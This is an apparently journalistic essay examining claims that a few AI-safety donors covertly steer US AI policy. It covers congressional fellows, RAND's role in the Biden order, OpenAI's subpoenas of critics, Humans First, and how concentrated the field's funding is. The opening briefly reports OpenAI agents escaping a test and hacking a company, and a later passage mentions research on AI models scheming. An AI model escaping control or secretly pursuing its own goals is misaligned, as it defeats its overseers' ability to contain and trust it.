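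The distinction between hypothetical and present harms has also become less clear. Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face when she criticised the pause letter in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test hacked the company. The incident was a small, real example of the loss of control that FLI had warned about. It also fits what Mitchell and her co-authors had written about accountability, because OpenAI had built the agents and was running the test.

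## The charge that a few donors run a hidden political network

Researchers who considered the risk of human extinction a distraction also wondered how the subject had reached Congress so quickly. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico explained this by reporting that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for AI specialists to work in the offices that were writing the rules. Since then a senator, a White House adviser, OpenAI's lawyers and journalists on the left and the right have all suspected some version of a hidden network.

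The accusation is most persuasive when it allows that everyone involved is sincere about AI. Suppose a senator hears about catastrophic risk from a fellow in her office, reads about it in a think tank's report, sees a poll showing voters are worried, and then meets a campaign group that wants a law. She will probably conclude that four independent parties agree. If one donor funds all four without her knowing, she may give that donor's opinion four times its proper weight. The donor needn't tell anyone what to say, because it can fund people who already agree with it.

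### Fellows in Congress

Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows through Horizon, the charity it had helped Remco Zwetsloot launch. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to help him with AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and two congressional committees involved in AI rules.

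Nobody seems to have disputed the placements or the money. But *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described the influence as covert, which is harder to defend. Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship under its own name and listed congressional offices among the possible hosts. It also published the names of its first 15 fellows. Most of this was on the funder's website, although a voter who called Senator Young's office about AI would hardly have known to look there.

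Critics quoted by Politico inferred that the fellows were steering Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would bind technology companies now. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and help smaller developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that limits on who may do risky work would instead favour the companies already in the lead. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the beginning.

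The senators' later work doesn't suggest that anyone had captured their offices. In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a roadmap for AI policy. Its most prominent recommendation was to spend $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research, and it proposed neither licences nor a pause. Congress never passed Blumenthal's licensing plan. The fellows may still have affected details that no outsider can trace, but they were competing with much better funded lobbyists. Lazzaro noted that five technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

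Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* looked for the fellows' effect on one policy, controls on the export of advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls. In its profiles, Horizon described one fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as "supporting export controls", and another as researching them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

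These examples show that fellows worked on a subject that interested their funder's circle, but not that they changed anyone's mind. Banks was a well-known hawk on China who didn't need an effective altruist to persuade him, and Congress left his bill out of that year's final defence act. According to the Examiner, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows had published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

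Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that it was a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had a stake. He also described the AI industry as inserting its staff into Congress, which is less accurate, because the salaries came from a charity. His conflict-of-interest objection still applies, since Dustin Moskovitz, who provided most of the charity's early money, had invested in Anthropic. Horizon replied that it did not screen applicants for their ideology.

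The same facts have supported opposite stories. Politico's sources worried that the fellows would protect big technology companies from regulation. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, retold Politico's findings as a story about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation.

A week after Bordelon's first article, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, described a more varied set of funders. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy depended on money from Open Philanthropy, which it received through Rethink Priorities. Eric Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth company, was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. Daniel Colson's AI Policy Institute had started with money from donors in technology and finance whom it did not name. Both men had organised effective altruist student groups years earlier, though Colson now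 kept his distance from the movement. Matsakis concluded that such groups belonged to one ideological tradition. This is a weaker claim than that the same people controlled them, but a legislator who met all three groups would still have wanted to know it.

Of the three, the AI Policy Institute gave outsiders the most reason for suspicion. It met lawmakers and published polls that news outlets reported widely, but the public could not find out who had paid for either activity. Jaan Tallinn's fund publicly listed a $1.6 million grant to the institute only in 2025.

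### RAND and the Biden order

In December 2023 Bordelon reported that RAND, a think tank that has advised the American government since the 1940s, had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had earlier founded the Georgetown think tank CSET with money from Open Philanthropy. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that RAND exists to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

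That week, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the government's AI Safety Institute. They worried that the institute would pay outside groups for poor research. They said findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from expert criticism. They asked for a staff briefing on how NIST would award the money, as Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported.

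The lawmakers did not name RAND as a grant recipient in this letter, although people often describe it as a protest against a planned grant to RAND. They cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research whose quality troubled them. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) added that NIST had reportedly engaged two outside groups and would not identify them, and then considered what would follow if RAND was one. NIST had not confirmed the reported grant to RAND.

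The lawmakers had some reason to criticise the RAND report, which presented early findings before the experiment was complete. In January 2024 RAND published the full results, which showed that teams planning a biological attack with a chatbot's help did not produce significantly more workable plans than teams with only the internet. A think tank trying to spread fear for a donor would have had little reason to publish this result.

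In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, criticised RAND in a letter to Matheny. He argued that Biden's order was a plan to control speech and protect established AI companies, and that the people behind it were all connected. Several of his claims can be compared with other records.

| Cruz's claim | The record |
|---|---|
| RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting the order | RAND acknowledged making initial recommendations; Politico reported "substantial" written drafts |
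| The order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had given to Congress | The official, Jeff Alstott, had made them at a public hearing six weeks before the order |
| Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 | Correct: $5.5 million in April and $10.5 million in October |
| Open Philanthropy is the "charitable arm" of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI | It gives away the fortune of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, though Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic |
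| Matheny sits on the trust that oversees Anthropic | He had left it in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Matheny sits on Horizon's board | The Examiner places him on its advisory board "at one point"; he was not one of its first three voting directors |

The money matters more than the errors. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend the April gift, and he used it for a policy training programme and a research fund. He could also decide how to spend the October gift, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, which arrived in the month that Biden signed the order. RAND takes in more than $300 million a year, mostly from the federal government, so neither gift was large enough to buy control of the institution. But a few million dollars that RAND's president can spend freely can make a large difference to one new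 programme. Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million to the RAND centre that Alstott directed.

The RAND case is better evidence of influence than the Horizon case. A donor worried about catastrophic risk funded RAND's work on emerging technology, and RAND staff helped the White House write rules about that risk. Cruz inferred from this that RAND was serving AI companies and a campaign of censorship. His evidence for the censorship claim was that RAND had held federal contracts to study misinformation and had published a paper suggesting rules for how AI platforms moderate content. The part of the order that Politico linked to RAND dealt mainly with safety testing and reports to the government on very powerful models.

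### The map and the billion dollars

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, tried to map the whole network, which she calls the AI existential risk ecosystem. Her map includes hundreds of university laboratories, charities and blogs. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor, and concluded that the movement was top-down rather than grassroots. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) gives her funding total as more than $1 billion.

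In a post saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that two earlier summaries had put the total at $500 million and $883 million, and that neither included the $665 million FLI received in 2021. Including it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. But almost all of the $665 million was Buterin's gift, and FLI has spent only part of it. Without that gift, both totals fall below $1 billion. Her figure was too high as a measure of spending when she published it, but it is probably too low now, because the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates about $540 million in grants for 2025 alone.

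A map of this kind shows who gave money to whom and who uses similar language. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". He pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the donors are known for.

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* makes a related accusation, that the movement drew people in with global poverty and then turned to AI. It dates the change to 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority. Open Philanthropy made that decision publicly and kept funding malaria prevention, so anyone who disliked the new direction could see it and leave.

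In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. He called the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its funding "propaganda money". He cited as evidence a survey in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that the organisation saw enormous potential in AI, and that leaders of both parties shared its concern about the risks.

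The survey does not support Sacks's conclusion that the donors' spending made Americans pessimistic about AI. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which reports the same two figures, also gives 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands, where these donors have spent far less on public campaigns. It also shows that American optimism had risen slightly since 2022, a period that includes the pause letter and most of the spending Sacks objected to.

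More recent spending would better support Sacks's case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the donors had concentrated on elite institutions for a decade, and that advocates had only lately begun to pay popular video makers. ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that got 1.8 million views. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the aim was to close an "awareness gap" among the public. This is paid persuasion on a large scale, but ControlAI is not hiding it, since it discusses its strategy in interviews.

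### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected a different billionaire, Elon Musk, of backing its critics. Musk had sued the company in 2024 over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers used the case to send subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, to non-profits that had criticised the plan. NBC News counted at least seven recipients, including Encode, FLI, the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

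On 10 October 2025, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, publicly described a subpoena he had received from OpenAI. A sheriff's deputy had brought it to his home that August as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI demanded information about Encode's funders and its dealings with Musk, as well as Calvin's private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, the California safety law, and Calvin waited to speak until the governor had signed it. He accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Musk to intimidate its critics and to suggest that Musk was behind all of them.

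Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect asked him to list every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public with whom his group had discussed the restructuring. He wrote that he would happily have answered "man I wish" if the company had only asked whether Musk was funding him.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and Kwon thought it fair to ask who was paying for that. This is a reasonable basis for asking about Encode's funding, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill, or why it subpoenaed the Midas Project, which had not joined Musk's side in court.

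Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticised the company. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He warned that OpenAI must not become a frightening power instead of a virtuous one. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, objected to what she called intimidation tactics.

Calvin said Encode had declined to hand over documents, told OpenAI that Musk was not involved, and heard nothing more. When Kwon defended the subpoenas, he did not identify any payment from Musk to Encode or the Midas Project. Musk is indirectly connected to Encode because he gave money to FLI, which has funded Encode. But FLI has relied mostly on Buterin's gift since 2021, so little of Musk's money, if any, can have reached Encode that way. Johnston said the subpoenas had made it hard for his group to buy insurance.

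### The administration against effective altruism

In September 2026, days after Dario Amodei and other executives called for slower AI development, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks repeated his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

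Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. He had first made that complaint in February, when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of its models. That dispute was over contract terms and had little to do with the risk of extinction.

Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, explained why effective altruism made a convenient target. In a 2024 survey, 70% of its members leaned left, most were white, male and highly educated, and their average age was 32. Attacking them let officials dismiss a widespread worry as the belief of a strange minority. This doesn't seem to have worked, since a Politico poll taken around that time found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

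Officials could point to real links between the movement and the companies besides Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Many of Anthropic's early employees and funders had ties to effective altruism. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Neither she nor her brother Dario identifies as an effective altruist. Friendship and marriage can explain how an idea spread through a small circle, but they are not evidence of a "hoax", which would require the people in that circle to have invented the danger.

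In *The $43 Billion Machine*, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, accused the network of copying California's SB 53 in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee, and of using fellowships to place sympathetic people throughout the government. It also warned that tens of billions of dollars would follow once Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, began to sell their shares. The pledges are real and the sums could be enormous, but this is a forecast about money the founders have mostly not yet given. The field's total grants in 2025 were little more than 1% of the $43 billion in the title.

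The left opposed Trump but remained critical of the movement. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, mocked the administration for starting the feud "seemingly unprompted", but argued that Silicon Valley's elite had taken up effective altruism because it justified hoarding wealth. On this account, the donors' philosophy excuses their power over everyone else, whereas Sacks sees it as a threat to American industry.

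The effective altruism movement responded in November, in interviews with the news agency AFP around a conference in New York. By then the New York Post had called it a "wacky cult", and a White House memo had accused its members of caring more about shrimp than families, a reference to their work on animal welfare. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them sincerely, and said it could explain them better. Others stressed that it had no leader or spokesperson. Robinson also said that effective altruism was not the same as AI safety, and that global health had received much more of its money for many years, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

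Robinson was probably right about the past, but his point may already be out of date. The *AI safety funder bulletin* projects that AI safety grants will reach about $1.8 billion in 2026, more than Coefficient Giving spent on all its causes in 2025. The charge about donors could also be true of a movement without a leader, because a few people can decide which organisations are able to pay their staff even if no one is in charge of the movement's ideas.

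### Humans First

The most specific accusation of astroturfing is against Humans First, a campaign group that holds town hall meetings and supports state laws on AI. It describes itself as a nonpartisan social movement that puts AI's future "in the hands of everyday people". The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile investigation by a conservative newsletter, calls it a fake grassroots movement built to infiltrate the right.

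According to The Dossier, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated Humans First in California while both worked at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and set up a companion lobbying organisation two months later. The group's website mentioned neither man. Zhang co-founded CAIS, which has received over $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The Dossier also reported that most of the people on the group's early Instagram page were staff of organisations close to effective altruism.

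The best-known recruit to Humans First was Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon who has written against transhumanism for years. The group presented him as a co-founder and later as a senior fellow. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had invited Allen to a private meeting in Manhattan and then to the New Orleans conference that produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The Dossier acknowledged that the conservatives who signed the declaration, such as Bannon and Glenn Beck, might be sincere, but complained that the organisers had "harvested" views they did not create.

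Much of the rest is inference. The Dossier did not document a payment from CAIS or Coefficient Giving to Humans First, relying instead on the founders' jobs and on grants to their employer. It called the group a "censorship vehicle" without quoting any proposal by Humans First to restrict speech. It also described FLI as another organisation funded by effective altruists, although most of FLI's money came from Buterin. It printed no response from Zhang, Agarwal or Humans First, and the only defence it included was the group's slogan.

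Nobody has shown that Humans First paid people to attend its town halls, as happened in Entergy's campaign in New Orleans, and Allen's opinions are his own. But if The Dossier described the website correctly, someone who went to a meeting to hear from "everyday people" could not easily have learned that a founder of a leading AI safety organisation had created the group. Incorporation papers are public, but hardly anyone reads them before going to a meeting. A sentence on the website naming the founder would have answered most of the complaint, and leaving it out made the group easier for opponents to criticise.

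### The request to investigate foreign influence

In July 2026 six Republican members of the House asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on American AI policy (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). Their letter concerned Chinese and Russian state media, and non-profits that they linked to Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China, rather than the donors discussed above. The members were worried mainly about campaigns against data centres and other AI infrastructure, and relied heavily on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute. They wanted the department to check whether any of the groups they cited should have registered as foreign agents. They did not name Coefficient Giving, FLI, CAIS, Horizon or Humans First.

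## Whether shared money and staff amount to coordination

Politico, Nirit Weiss-Blatt and The Dossier built their cases mostly from links between people, such as grants, old jobs and board seats. Many of these links are real, and the dispute is over what they prove, because "coordinated" can mean anything from agreeing with somebody to taking orders from them.

### Four levels of coordination

| Level | What it means | Evidence that would show it |
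|---|---|---|
| Shared beliefs | People hold similar views about AI | Their writings, the events they attend, the causes they give to |
| A shared funder | Organisations take money from the same donor | Grant databases, tax returns, published lists of supporters |
| Joint planning | Organisations agree who will do what in a particular action | Drafts, meeting notes, a common budget, or an open statement that they organised it together |
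| Direction by a funder | A donor decides what an organisation does, and it complies | Instructions, grant terms that specify the action, money withdrawn after a refusal |

Shared funding, joint planning and instructions from a donor each need their own evidence. Organisations can plan together without sharing a donor, as unions and churches did when they helped to draft the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and a donor can fund two groups that never speak to each other. Finding shared funders, however many, doesn't prove that any of them gave instructions.

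A shared funder is especially weak evidence of coordination in a field with one dominant donor. Suppose a donor supports 70% of the organisations in a field and never tells any of them what to do. Two organisations picked at random have a 49% chance of both taking the donor's money (0.7 × 0.7). If an investigator checks four organisations that someone has worked for, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of them takes the donor's money. The investigator would find much the same links if the donor did give orders.

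### The Stanford Review's investigation

On 29 October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), which tried to prove coordination in one campaign. It alleged "a premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, using both *Pacing the Frontier* (the July letter from AI companies' employees) and the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Wang looked for effective altruists in the two non-profits behind the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode.

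#### Guidelight's leaders

Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. This is evidence of shared beliefs, at least at the time. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the same forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once identified as effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. An old account therefore doesn't show what its owner believes now, since the owner may have given up the movement's ideas or only its name.

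Hedley's jobs are more informative. Hedley was a director from 2024 to 2025 at Longview Philanthropy, the second largest AI safety funder in 2025. Someone who has just left a funder knows how it chooses grantees and whom to call there, so it would be useful to know whether Longview has paid for any of Guidelight's work. Wang instead pointed out that Longview had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation. That foundation collapsed more than a year before Hedley joined Longview, and its money has no obvious connection to a letter written in 2026. Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Those grants go to the institute, not to Guidelight, so Guidelight shares that funder only indirectly.

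Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, previously worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. Wang called its founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist", but the institute exists to promote technological progress, so Adler's job there is weak evidence of a plot to slow technology down. Wang also found that Adler had given money to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, most of whose funds come from a group that Anthropic mainly finances. Adler and Anthropic evidently wanted some of the same candidates to win. But the donation is at most evidence of shared beliefs, because the money went from Adler to the committee and gave Anthropic no influence over him.

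Hedley and Adler share another former employer, OpenAI, which explains their interest in the letter at least as well as effective altruism does. Adler worked there on safety, and Hedley advised the company on policy and ethics. In 2025 Hedley also helped organise an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring.

Other links are easy to find. *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a Guidelight researcher's earlier work at LG, MIT and two research groups in the same circle, Forethought and GovAI. He is probably the Joe Kwon who told MIT students in 2023 why he had signed the pause letter. The same people do appear repeatedly, as they would in any small field where experienced staff are scarce.

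#### Encode's funders

Wang relied on the list of supporters on Encode's website, which includes Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's records also list a grant to Encode the year before the letter. Tallinn supports many other AI safety organisations, so Encode shares a funder with them. The grant would be evidence that the funder directed Encode only if it had come with terms about the letter.

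Encode has allies well outside effective altruism. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, lists Encode and FLI among the signatories of a joint statement on AI, alongside the Communications Workers of America, Oxfam America and the National Domestic Workers Alliance. If every association were a sign of control, this list would be evidence that the unions run Encode.

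#### What the organisers planned and what they hid

The letter's website credits Guidelight and Encode with "organizational support", which shows that there was joint planning. Every open letter is planned in advance in this sense, since somebody has to write it and collect the names. More useful questions are who decided what the letter would request and whether the organisers hid anything that readers would have wanted to know.

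The best-documented outside influence on the letter's wording came from OpenAI, which Sam Altman said had helped to shape it. A year earlier, OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode for its private messages. Two organisations in open conflict could therefore contribute to the same text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single network controlled by a few donors. A donor would also have had little influence over the signatories, whose salaries come from AI companies. If anyone outside the two non-profits steered the letter, the evidence suggests it was a company. That is stronger support for the charge that safety warnings serve the industry than for Wang's charge.

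OpenAI's role is also the most important fact that readers of the letter could not see. Guidelight and Encode put their names on the website, and Encode publishes a list of its supporters.

#### The timing

Wang's sequence of events begins on 21 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the hack. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Wang noted that Anthropic ranked second among Lieu's campaign contributors for 2025–26 and first among Obernolte's. American companies may not give directly to candidates for Congress, so these rankings combine donations from a company's employees and its political committee. The rankings suggest that people at Anthropic liked both men. Both bills were introduced five days before the letter, so the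 letter can't have prompted them.

Campaigners were openly asking for a slowdown before the hack became public. On 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered an essay in which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Thomas Larsen, one of the essay's authors, wanted the last stages of development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

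The same group had no ready-made plan for American law. Eight days after the letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier*, in which they explained what they took the letter's key phrase to mean. They said they had spent "the better part of a week" thinking up domestic rules, which they described as less polished than their international plan, and hoped to have something better in a few months. They also suggested starting with American regulation, although the letter had asked for an international effort. Other groups may have been better prepared. But if a network had been planning a government-mandated slowdown, one of its best-known members would presumably have started work on domestic rules before the campaign began.

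Wang also described the letter as a call to slow AI development, but the letter asked for the tools to do so later. Some people signed it because it did not ask for a slowdown.

#### Coordination in the open

The Pro-Human AI Coalition coordinates openly, and far more than Wang showed that Guidelight and Encode did. It has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, and FLI's Anthony Aguirre co-founded it. Its website lists shared "workstreams", including one to align work on state, federal and international policy and another to develop messages "proven to move people from concern to action".

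This is joint planning of policy and publicity, but a legislator who hears the same message from several members can look up how they are connected. People who went to Humans First's meetings could not check the group's connections as easily if, as The Dossier reported, its website did not name its founders.

### How concentrated the money is

A donor can have a large effect on a field without organising a letter, and Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor to AI safety. Published figures vary widely on how large a donor it is.

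| Source | Period | Coefficient Giving's grants | Share of the field | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Funds the Watchdogs* | Since 2017 | About $336 million | 30–40% | Tracked funding for AI safety research |
| Transformer | January 2024 to about the end of 2025 | Over $205 million | Not given | Grants for "navigating transformative AI" |
| *AI safety funder bulletin* | 2025 | About $400 million | About 74% | One compiler's estimates from public information |

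The lowest share comes from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter investigation from mid-2026. Its total looks several years out of date, because Coefficient Giving reported spending $157 million on technical safety research in 2025 alone. The figure in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* covers a narrower set of grants than the bulletin's, and funders often disclose grants months after making them.

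The 74% is one of the bulletin's rough estimates divided by another, so it could be off by a good deal. It is still the most recent figure, and it puts one funder's share at well over half.

The other large funders overlap more than their number suggests. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits Tallinn's fund with $150 million since 2019 and Longview with $198 million for reducing AI risk, but finds that much of this money goes to the same organisations. Even a $10.9 million AI safety programme at the National Science Foundation, a government agency, was a partnership with Open Philanthropy.

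Redwood Research, which tests safety methods for AI companies, is an example of a charity that depends on a few grants. Its income fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. American charities often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it, so the fall may not mean that any donor withdrew support. But Redwood had to draw on its savings until more large grants arrived, and its director would have known roughly how many funders could provide one.

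### How a donor shapes a field without giving orders

Suppose ten people want to start AI policy groups. Three favour working with the AI companies, three want a ban, and four want something else. A donor who sincerely believes in working with the companies funds the first three, and most of the others give up. Five years later, the surviving groups largely agree with one another and with the donor, although nobody was given instructions or changed their mind.

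Applicants can also adapt to what they think a donor wants. In May 2026 the founder of Coordinal Research, which built tools for AI safety research, wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them", according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He was not a neutral source, because Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million. The director of the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington lobbying group that ran short of money in 2025, complained that he never learned how many edited bills or meetings with officials the field's funders expected for $2 million. He also found that the largest funders used no formal criteria for most grants on AI governance. The safest choice for an applicant who doesn't know the criteria is to propose a project like those already funded.

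Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, thinks something similar has happened in research. Transformer reported that he has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a neural network) "misguided", and attributed it partly to Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Others think the method is promising, so its popularity may owe more to its merits than Hendrycks allows.

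Coefficient Giving has lately become more active in deciding which organisations exist. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes a job advertisement from May 2026 that described a shift to "strategy-driven creation of new grantees". Staff would identify a gap, recruit founders and help them start. As in an incubator, the funder chooses an organisation's purpose before recruiting its founders. This comes close to directing the organisation when it is founded, even if the funder never interferes again.

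People in the field have also alleged direct interference. One said they had seen Open Philanthropy try to restrain several efforts to explain the dangers of AI bluntly to policymakers, apparently because it thought the messengers were too inexperienced. They added that this had become less common. The account includes no names or documents, so outsiders can't check it. If it is accurate, the field's largest funder was using its influence to keep alarming messages away from politicians, which is the opposite of what Wang alleged.

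Funders and grantees can also have conflicts of interest without any sign that the funder has acted on them. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on their safety practices, and he also led an early investment round in Anthropic. Anthropic consistently comes first in SaferAI's ratings, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. But SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5, which an investor would not have wanted. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no published conflict-of-interest policy at SaferAI. Publishing one would help readers more than speculation about Tallinn's motives.

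Transformer, which often reports critically on this subject, is a Coefficient Giving grantee. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* states that Coefficient is its main funder and that it keeps its editorial independence. Transformer's article on insularity gives some support to the claim of independence, since it criticises the circle that Coefficient funds and mentions the grant.

METR, which tests advanced models before release, has tried to avoid the problem by finding donors outside the usual group, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. It still depends on AI companies for access to the models.

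### Agreement from a shared culture

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that AI safety is an "epistemic community", a group with common values and common ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. On this account, people in the field agree because the same institutions formed their views, without any donor having to tell them what to think.

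They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and follows online forums about how to do the most good. The student takes a job building language models and reads the community's safety research in the evenings. Ahmed and colleagues studied four parts of this culture:

- Web forums and career advice bring people in and direct them towards certain jobs.
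- Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive make the danger seem urgent and measurable.
- Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems.
- Prize competitions reward outsiders for working on those problems.

Some of these institutions also select who can join. Transformer found that to join the AI Alignment Forum, a site for researchers, newcomers must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Applications to MATS, a training programme for people entering the field, rose about twentyfold in three years, so it now rejects most applicants.

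Bankman-Fried's bankruptcy provided a rough test of the two explanations. If the community agreed because of a donor's instructions, losing one of its largest donors should have weakened that agreement. Ahmed and colleagues observed that the community was "still going strong" afterwards. The test is imperfect because Open Philanthropy remained a donor, but Bankman-Fried's grantees did not abandon their views when his money disappeared.

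The cultural explanation also has limits. Ahmed and colleagues described how the community maintains its ideas, but did not measure how many people changed their minds because of a forum or a prize. Many may have joined because they already agreed. The evidence may have persuaded others, as it has climate scientists, who also share conferences, journals and funders. Culture and money are also not fully separate, since donors paid for much of the career advice and many of the prizes. A donor who funds the institutions that form people's opinions may have more lasting influence than one who tells a charity what to publish.

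A closed community can also be sincerely wrong. Transformer quotes researchers who studied claims that AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue goals of their own. The researchers found that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers. They warned of "groupthink", although they wanted scientists to take the risk seriously. If the same few people produce the research, review it and advise the government, their mistakes can spread without anyone conspiring.

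### Divisions over strategy and money

AI safety organisations disagree about the most basic question of strategy, whether to help AI companies behave better or to stop them. FLI wants to prohibit superintelligence, while Redwood and METR work with the companies trying to build it. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take over. Hendrycks made a related attack in the same magazine, warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with happy machines. His own organisation had received nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, but the money did not secure his lasting obedience.

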